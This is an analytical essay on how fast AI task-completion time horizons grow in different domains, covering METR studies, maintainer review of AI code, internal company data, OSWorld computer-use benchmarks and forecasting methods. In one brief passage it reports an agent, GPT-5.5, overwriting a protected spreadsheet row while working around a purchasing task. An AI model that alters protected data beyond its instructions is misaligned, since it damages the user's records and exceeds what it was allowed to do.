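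AI could fall short on real work in two ways. Its horizon there could be shorter than on benchmarks by a constant factor, or it could also grow more slowly. If the benchmark horizon is k times as long as the real-work horizon, and both double every D months, real work lags by a fixed delay:

delay = D × log₂ k

If the time horizons for easily tested work and real work both double every four months, an eightfold gap between them keeps real work 12 months behind. But if the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months, the gap grows to 64-fold after two years. A constant gap of any size is compatible with a general trend, but a slower rate for real work would mean that the trend is partly a feature of work that is easy to test.

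### METR's messiness test

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues checked whether models were improving more slowly on the messier tasks in their own suite. They listed 16 properties that make real work messy, such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. They then scored the messiness of every task that takes people at least a minute, about 100 in all, and compared how models did on the messier and tidier halves.

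Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports the view that the gap between the two halves stays constant over time.

The comparison between messier and tidier tasks gives limited support for the rates carrying over to messy work, because even the messiest tasks in the suite have automatic scoring. Each half contains only about 50 tasks. Models from before 2023 could do hardly any of them, so the trends cover about two years. The comparison also used success rates instead of horizons. If β were 0.3 on the messier tasks and 0.6 on the tidier ones, the same rise in success would amount to twice as many doublings on the messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out much slower trends on the tasks that make up a software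 engineer's job.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's main result should have been performance on the messier half of its tasks, since those are closest to real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of them. Witkin also lists five ways METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks limit the agent's resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment typically changes only when the agent changes it.

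These are good reasons to expect shorter horizons on real work, but a low success rate doesn't show that progress is slow. Witkin separately argues that the doubling time may be longer than METR's estimate, because METR's baseliners often worked outside their speciality. Specialists might be much faster on long tasks but hardly any faster on short ones. Suppose they needed two hours for a task that took baseliners eight, but still needed ten minutes for a ten-minute task. The longer task would then take 12 times as long as the shorter one instead of 48, and a doubling time of four months would become about six.

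Some of Witkin's other evidence points the opposite way. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on short tasks, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead and an eight-hour task has almost none, the longer task takes 96 times as long, rather than 48. The doubling time would then fall from four months to 3.4. Witkin is right that uneven errors in the human times could change the rate, but the direction is unclear.

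Models may also have seen some of the tasks in training, which would make benchmark progress look faster than progress on a company's private work. Witkin estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR drew from HCAST, its main collection, carry some risk of having been in training data. The effect on the trend seems modest, since leaving out the public tasks shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 0.7 doublings.

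METR did not comment to Transformer, which published Witkin's article, before the article appeared. But METR concedes much of the point about realism on its measurements page. It says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual work that takes a person two hours, and that it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This does not settle the disagreement about growth. One reader of the article replied that critics should make concrete predictions about where the trend will fail, and added that an earlier prediction, that it would not extend beyond software, was probably wrong.

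### Would maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a more direct comparison, which scored the same code by automated tests and by human review. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automated tests, but on a real project a maintainer also has to approve it. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects review 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

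The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automated tests did. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR does not regard this gap as a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because each model had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review.

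Scores also rose more slowly with maintainers, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 and METR calls the evidence weak. The difference depends heavily on GPT-5, whose code quality was substantially worse than that of the four Claude models. Without GPT-5, which was not the best available model on this benchmark, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Scores rose more slowly with maintainers in two of the three projects, but seemed to rise faster in the third, scikit-learn.

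METR converted both sets of results into 50% horizons:

| Model | Horizon with automated tests | Horizon with maintainers | Ratio of rounded horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

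Every model had a shorter horizon when maintainers judged its fixes. Part of the gap probably reflects strict reviewing. Maintainers approved only 68% of human fixes, and these horizons, which require 50% approval, seem to use the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for that rate.

The table doesn't show clearly whether the gap is growing. Between the first and last models, about 15 months apart, the horizon doubled 3.6 times with automated tests and twice with maintainers, so the doubling times are about 4 months and 7.5 months. If the comparison starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, they are about 10 and 17 months. The maintainer horizons also don't rise steadily, as the last three are 4, 2 and 8 minutes. METR calculated that the doubling time with automated tests could be from 158 months shorter than with maintainers to two months longer. The benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a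 range of lengths for a better estimate.

So the study found a different level but did not establish whether the slope differs. A larger study with newer models could, especially if it included longer tasks. Letting each agent respond to a reviewer's comments would also help, because a model might fail the first review but produce acceptable code on the second attempt.

### Work that needs judgment

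Some work can't be checked with tests the way code can. METR's November 2026 update included several tasks of this kind, alongside the checkable ones behind its 3.6-month doubling time. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

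The models have nevertheless improved. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is consistent with the lack of useful designs if METR's bar is lower than the standard its researchers would want a design to meet before using it. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

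Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from a change in verbal ratings. They would need judgment tasks of many lengths, human times for each, and enough successes to fit a curve. Successes may be rare for a long time. If one design in ten were good enough, a batch of 20 would contain no good ones about 12% of the time. If one in fifty were good enough, that would happen about two-thirds of the time. A model could therefore become five times as likely to produce a good design without a clear change in the results of a small study. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

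Progress may well be slower on work that is hard to score, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Scoring is difficult when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems caused much of the recent progress, time horizons on tasks that require judgment should grow more slowly unless the skills transfer. If a single general ability caused it, those horizons could be much shorter and still grow at the usual rate.

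The office-work study by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to measuring a rate for work that people must score. It found a shorter doubling time than for software, although the models' odds of success rose more slowly. Most of the work was probably less open-ended than designing an evaluation.

Many projects combine checkable work with judgment, and this could hide a slower rate for years. Take Ord's model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, and suppose checkable errors and errors of judgment both ruin a project. The two failure rates add up, so

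1/H = 1/H_c + 1/H_j

where H is the horizon for the whole project, and H_c and H_j are what it would be if the agent made only checkable errors or only errors of judgment. In the invented example below, H_c doubles every four months and H_j every 12.

| Months | Checkable errors only | Errors of judgment only | Whole project | Gap between first and third horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.25-fold |
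| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2-fold |
| 24 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 5-fold |
| 36 | 512 hours | 32 hours | 30 hours | 17-fold |

In the first year, the whole-project horizon doubles about every five months, which would be hard to distinguish from four months in noisy data. By the third year, it doubles only about every ten months. Most failures on METR's messier tasks in 2025 may have come from the kinds of error that training was quickly removing. Similar trends in that study therefore don't guarantee similar trends later.

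### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how well agents do the work that employees give them. The most prominent example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents affect its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, overall, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

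*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the internal data with benchmark forecasts. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them, and so miss much of the messiness of real work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

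Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. But the 26.7 hours was converted from ECI scores and looks too high. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks at 50% success. Horizons at 80% are usually about a fifth as long, which would be only about five and a half hours. The 33- and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's model with its own ECI score, are fairer measures of how benchmarks differ from real work.

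Even the 33-fold gap depends on the success threshold. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of about three hours, its success rate falls more slowly with task length than is typical in METR's suite (a slope of roughly 0.4 rather than 0.6). Its 50% horizon would be a little over two hours, about 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas METR's typical slope implies five times. The gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's work would then be about 15-fold at 50% success. This assumes that OpenAI's 80% and 46% figures describe much the same agents.

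Unreasonable requests could produce such a gap. Critics of Naam's analysis raised the possibility that some of the tasks were impossible. They also objected to the use of the ECI and suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. If 15% of the tasks employees assign fail regardless of length, because the request is too vague or can't be met, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. But as long as the share of impossible tasks stayed at 15%, the doubling time would not change.

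METR and OpenAI may also base their human times on different kinds of workers. METR's task lengths reflect newcomers' speed, whereas *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's internal horizons use the time of people who know its systems, this difference alone could account for much of the gap.

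That September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because an agent can complete some long, well-defined tasks while still failing at more than a fifth of the ordinary requests that take half an hour.

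All these differences are in the level of the horizon, and each could leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolation or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, it would be strong evidence that the horizon grows more slowly on real work, since the data come from a leading developer and cover work it wants done.

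Four months is too short to establish this. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon should grow about 2.2-fold between June and October. If the first and last estimates could each be off by a factor of 1.5, the measured growth could be anything from a slight decline to a nearly fivefold increase. Models also improve in steps, so a company that released its main models in May and November would show almost no growth in between, even if its long-run trend was unchanged.

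The work probably changed too. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on training-run checks and 25% on complex inference coding. If checks fall from 60% of the tasks to 40%, and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate drops from 57% to 47%, although the agents are no worse at either. Horizons adjust for task length, but not for a shift towards harder tasks of the same length.

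OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, with the files and instructions as they were at the time, and running each new model on it. Employees would have to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. At METR's current rate, the horizon on this sample would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If it doubled half as often, it would grow about tenfold, and the usual errors are too small to account for that difference.

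## How should progress in a lagging domain be forecast?

Most domains where AI lags have no fixed sample of past work on which to test each new model. A forecaster usually has a short time horizon, a handful of scores and a doubling time from another domain. Whether to use that doubling time depends on why the measured doubling times are similar across domains.

If growth in compute drives the growth in time horizons, the horizon in a lagging domain should grow steadily, at a pace that depends on how strongly the failure rate there responds to compute. Testing several sizes of the same model in that domain would then give a better forecast than other domains' doubling times. If models have one general ability, performance in the domain should improve whenever the ECI rises, even if no developer trains for it. One good estimate of the domain's horizon would then be enough to start a forecast,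 if a gain in ability adds about as many doublings there as elsewhere.

If models instead have many abilities that developers train in parallel, the forecast should depend on what developers choose to train. A lagging domain could catch up quickly if it has paying customers and checkable tasks, but might barely improve if it has neither. If the similar doubling times come from how researchers choose benchmarks or calculate horizons, other domains' rates are a poor guide, and the forecast should have a wide range.

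### The catch-up calculation

In March 2025, METR put computer-use horizons at about one-fiftieth of those for software, mathematics and science questions. Computer use therefore needed about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50) to reach software's level at the time, roughly 100 minutes. The table assumes that computer use started at two minutes.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100 minutes | Date | Forecast for June 2026 | Forecast for September 2026 |
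|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months | February 2027 | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 7 months | 39 months | June 2028 | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 20 months | 113 months | August 2034 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

The forecast depends much less on the size of the gap than on the doubling time. METR's range for the gap runs from 40-fold to 100-fold. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast would be 21 months at the low end and 27 months at the high end. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 17 months to the forecast, and changing it to 20 months adds more than seven years.

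Computer use can reach software's old level without catching up with software. If both horizons double every four months, software's horizon will be more than 80 hours when computer use reaches 100 minutes, and the gap will still be fiftyfold.

METR thought that domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. To grow from two minutes to an eight-hour workday in five years, a horizon must double at least every 7.6 months, and to reach a 40-hour week, at least every 5.9 months. Both increases are possible at the rates METR found for most domains, but not at the rate it found for driving.

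### Computer use since 2025

Scores on OSWorld, the main benchmark in METR's estimate, have risen quickly, but more slowly than some people expected. The best score was 42.5% in May 2025, and Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, expected it to exceed 85% by the end of the year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a later version of the benchmark, lists a best score of 72.6% for December 2025. Its first score above 85% came in July 2026, about seven months later than Ho expected.

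General-purpose models working without extra software improved from 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4, July 2025) to 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025), 72.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, March 2026) and 86.0% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026). People completed about 72% of the original tasks.

We can't tell from these scores whether the horizon has reached the forecast level, because the median task takes a person only 112 seconds. If we simplify by assuming that every task takes that long, the horizon implied by an 86% score depends almost entirely on the slope β, which nobody has measured for these tasks.

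| Assumed slope β | Horizon at a score of 86% | Doubling time, July 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 hours | 1.8 months |
| 0.6 | 15 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 1.2 | 5 minutes | 7 months |

Higher scores won't help much, because at β = 0.6 a 45-minute horizon would give a score of 94% and a 100-minute horizon 97%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference.

The longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are more useful because they take people a median of 1.6 hours, close to the 100-minute target. If computer use had reached that target, the best agent should complete roughly half of them. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6%.

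METR noted in 2025 that two benchmarks from one domain can give a rough estimate of β, although their tasks may differ in more than length. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks and 20.6% on the long ones, and the median human times are about 5.7 doublings apart. The log-odds of success fall by 2.97 over those 5.7 doublings, so β is about 0.52 and the horizon is about 16 minutes. Growth from two minutes to 16 is three doublings in 15 months, or one every five months. If errors in the starting and ending horizons added or removed up to one doubling, the doubling time would be between 3.8 and 7.5 months. That range excludes a rate as slow as driving's but includes the seven-month rate.

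Other results in the paper are reasons to distrust even this estimate. With a 16-minute horizon and β = 0.52, an agent should complete 38% of half-hour tasks and 14% of three-hour tasks. But the slightly weaker Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any task over 163 minutes. The new benchmark's tasks, especially the longest ones, are evidently harder for agents than expected from their length.

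One reason is that the tasks deliberately include situations that current agents handle badly. In a travel-booking task, for example, a person can easily close a pop-up window that keeps moving, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be. Among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. But it measures which tasks agents can do at a given time, not how fast they improve.

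Newer models do much better, but their published scores give credit for partly completed tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores, the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent satisfies. The best score rose from 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June to 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 by early September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task. Yutori lists this as a partial score too, so it doesn't mean that the model finished 72.6% of the tasks.

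Partial scores only loosely predict how many tasks a model completes. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). If Claude Fable 5.1 completes 30% of the tasks, its horizon is about half an hour, a little below the four-month forecast for September. If it completes half of them, computer use has already reached software's March 2025 level, five months early.

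Software horizons have also grown. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 45 times the 16 minutes estimated above for computer use in June. This crude comparison gives no sign that the fiftyfold gap had narrowed much by then.

### Combining a domain's own rate with the others

Most lagging domains have less data than computer use. A forecaster then has to decide how far to trust the domain's own trend and how far to trust the average of the others. Let r be the domain's own rate in doublings a year and s its standard error. Let μ be the average rate in comparable domains and τ the standard deviation of true rates between them. The usual method weights r and μ by the inverse of their variances:

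estimate = (r/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Suppose other domains average three doublings a year (μ = 3, a doubling time of four months), with a spread of τ = 1. The lagging domain's own trend is 0.6 doublings a year, the rate METR found for Tesla's driving software.

| Data on the lagging domain | Weight on its own rate | Estimate, doublings a year | Doubling time | Time to grow fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
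| Long, precise series (s = 0.2) | 96% | 0.7 | 17 months | 8 years |
| Short, noisy series (s = 1.5) | 31% | 2.3 | 5.3 months | 2.5 years |
| No series | 0% | 3 | 4 months | 1.9 years |

The calculation gives (0.6 × 25 + 3 × 1)/26 = 0.7 for the precise series and (0.6 × 0.44 + 3 × 1)/1.44 = 2.3 for the noisy one. A slow trend should therefore lower the forecast only moderately if it comes from a few noisy scores, but should largely replace the average if it has lasted many years.

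The estimate of 2.3 doublings a year has a standard error of about 0.8, so its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.9 doublings a year, or from one doubling every 19 months to one every three months. For a domain with no data series, such as making coffee, the interval is about one to five doublings a year.

Part of the variation among published rates is measurement error, which a forecaster should subtract when estimating the spread τ. If published rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a typical standard error of 0.7, the true spread is √(1.44 − 0.49), or about 1. But if slow domains are missing because nobody maintains benchmarks for them, the true spread is larger and the true average lower. With τ = 2, the estimate from the noisy series falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

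The forecaster has to choose the comparable domains before applying the formula, and that choice can matter more than any of this. Suppose the lagging domain is household robotics. If software, mathematics and cybersecurity are the right comparison, the estimate from the noisy series is 2.3 doublings a year, or one about every five months. If physical tasks are a better comparison, and they average one doubling a year with a spread of 0.5 (invented figures), the estimate from the same series is just under one doubling a year, so the doubling time is over a year.

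A forecast for one domain can be badly wrong even if it is based on a domain that seems comparable. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in 1997, but METR notes that Go took until 2016 and poker until 2017–2019. A forecaster in 1997 might well have treated the three games as comparable. But the programs for these games were separate systems, and developers now use one model in many domains, so progress may spread more easily today.

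An error common to all the other domains also makes μ wrong. Suppose noisy human times make every published rate too fast, so that the average is 3 doublings a year when it should be 2.1, while the lagging domain's own rate is accurate. Correcting the average lowers the estimate for the noisy series from 2.3 doublings a year to 1.6. Adding more domains with the same bias would make μ look more precise without making it more accurate. If the lagging domain's horizons had the same bias, the uncorrected average might still predict its next measured horizon well, but it would predict too early a date for when AI could do the work.

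Even in software, short-term forecasts can change quickly. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best software horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after one strong model appeared, Cotra expected over 100 hours, more than two doublings above the first estimate. A forecast for a domain with worse data should be at least as uncertain.

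### Four paths for a lagging domain

A lagging domain could keep a constant lag, catch up after developers train for it, keep growing more slowly than the leading domain, or stagnate. The table starts with a fiftyfold gap and assumes that the leading domain's time horizon doubles three times a year. The growth rates are examples.

| Path | Doublings a year | Gap after two years | What an observer would see | Explanations that favour it |
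|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 3 | 50-fold | New models lengthen both horizons by about the same factor | One general ability, or compute with similar exponents |
| Catch-up after targeted training | 5 | 3-fold | Faster growth at developers that train for the domain, with no matching rise elsewhere | Separate abilities that developers train in parallel |
| Persistently slower growth | 1.5 | 400-fold | A gap that widens over several generations of models | Compute with a smaller exponent, scarce training data, or benchmark selection that hid slow domains |
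| Stagnation | 0 | 3,200-fold | No improvement on tasks of any length while the ECI rises | Separate abilities, with no developer training this one |

If doubling times are usually similar across domains because of how researchers calculate horizons, the similarity favours none of the four paths. The paths also become harder to tell apart, because an error in the estimated slope can make a constant lag look like catch-up or slower growth.

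A year of data will rarely show whether a domain has a constant lag or is improving more slowly. After a year, a horizon with a constant lag and one that doubles half as often differ by only 1.5 doublings, and the usual error in one horizon is about one doubling. A domain may also be improving while its score stays flat, and shorter tasks or partial scores may reveal that progress.

In a 2025 comment on Ho's article, Thomas Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to economically valuable work would be harder by a constant factor but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates, leaving a constant lag. Another commenter expected slower improvement. Computer use has so far come closer to Kwa's prediction.

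But the computer-use results from July 2025 show that targeted work can matter a lot. OpenAI's o3 had nearly twice the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software tasks (110 minutes against 59), yet with a limit of 100 steps it scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified, against 35.6% for Claude. If a single ability determined both horizons, o3 should have been ahead on both. OpenAI's specialised computer-use model, which is much weaker than o3 at programming, also beat it, with 30.5%.

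Better software around o3 closed much of the gap without any change to the model. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website describes agentic frameworks that commonly have one model plan the work and another find where to click. In one such framework, Agent S2.5, o3 scored 56.0% with the same limit on steps. At β = 0.6, the rise from 23.0% to 56.0% equals 2.4 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the four-month rate. A lag caused by inaccurate clicking can therefore shrink quickly, but that gain can't be repeated.

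Specialised training has given shorter-lived advantages. In April 2026 the specialised model Holo3 scored 80.4%, while the best general model on Yutori's list scored 73.1%. By July a general model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had reached 80.7%. Developers also train general models to use computers, so the scores alone don't show whether the general models caught up through broader ability or similar training.

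### The slowest necessary skill

Most jobs need several skills, and an AI can't do the whole job until it is good enough at all of them. Suppose an invented research job requires an eight-hour horizon in three skills:

| Skill | Current horizon | Doublings a year | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 16 hours | 3 | Already there |
| Using desktop software | 30 minutes | 3 | 16 months |
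| Choosing worthwhile projects | 15 minutes | 1 | 5 years |

Averaging the skills gives a much earlier date. The geometric mean of the three horizons is about 76 minutes and the average rate is 2.3 doublings a year, so the average horizon reaches eight hours in 14 months. But the AI still can't choose projects well enough until nearly four years after that. Faster progress in programming would make the average reach eight hours earlier without making the job automatable any sooner.

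METR likewise said in 2025 that when AI research or the wider economy is automated would probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. It therefore wanted to know which skills are hardest for AI and how fast AI is improving at each.

A job's need for high reliability can add further delay. Ho calculates that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of under a minute at 99%, roughly a hundredfold less. A hundredfold increase takes 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Ho extrapolates the success curve well beyond the reliable data, but the estimate illustrates why a job where few mistakes are acceptable may take much longer to automate than one where somebody checks the results.

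The slowest-improving skill may be less of an obstacle if an AI can find a way around it. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 avoided much of the clicking by spending 78% of its effort on writing code, calling programs directly or editing files. This was efficient but sometimes went wrong. In a purchasing task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases.

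People can also keep doing the part of a job that AI can't. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual speed, output per person can rise at most tenfold. That would be a huge economic change long before full automation. In practice, though, the remaining work can reduce or erase the gain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review became the bottleneck for AI-written code, so more code did not lead to more finished software.

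High average ability also doesn't guarantee success at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test covers one employer at one time, so it does not measure the rate of improvement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, handles the problem by forecasting separate milestones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that excels at tasks such as implementing experiments, but not necessarily at coming up with ideas or prioritizing experiments. A superhuman AI researcher must excel at all of these, so it can't arrive before the superhuman coder.

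The group originally used METR's software horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding, but now considers it a weak basis for that estimate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards.

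As of August 2026, they prefer instead to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate the doubling time of the speed-up minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, this quantity is 0.5. After two doublings it would be 2, and engineers would work three times as fast. The speed-up is an effect on real work, so it already reflects some skills that benchmarks miss. But it may grow more slowly once AI lacks only the hardest skills.

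In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

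The biggest reason is METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They then extrapolate in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They get mid-2028 from the speed-ups that employees report, late 2027 from the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and February 2027 from their full model.

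Their forecast does include research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, which could well be the slowest skill to improve. Extrapolating it in a straight line gives July or September 2027. But in the median run of the full model, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That level comes from the model's assumptions and the observed acceleration, not from a direct test. If taste is further behind, or improves more slowly than the rest of AI research, the forecast dates are too early. The extrapolations agree with each other, but this is limited reassurance because several depend on the same evidence about Anthropic.

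The record of past forecasts supports short timelines in general, but an average can hide large differences between measures. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months were too slow, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the expected pace, and later at 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but by mid-2025 SWE-bench Verified scores had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount.

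Faster AI research could eventually shorten the lags. If it tripled the pace of progress in every skill, the five years AI would need to learn to choose worthwhile projects in the hypothetical job would shrink to 20 months. The gain would be smaller where progress depends on collecting driving data or waiting months to learn whether a decision was right.
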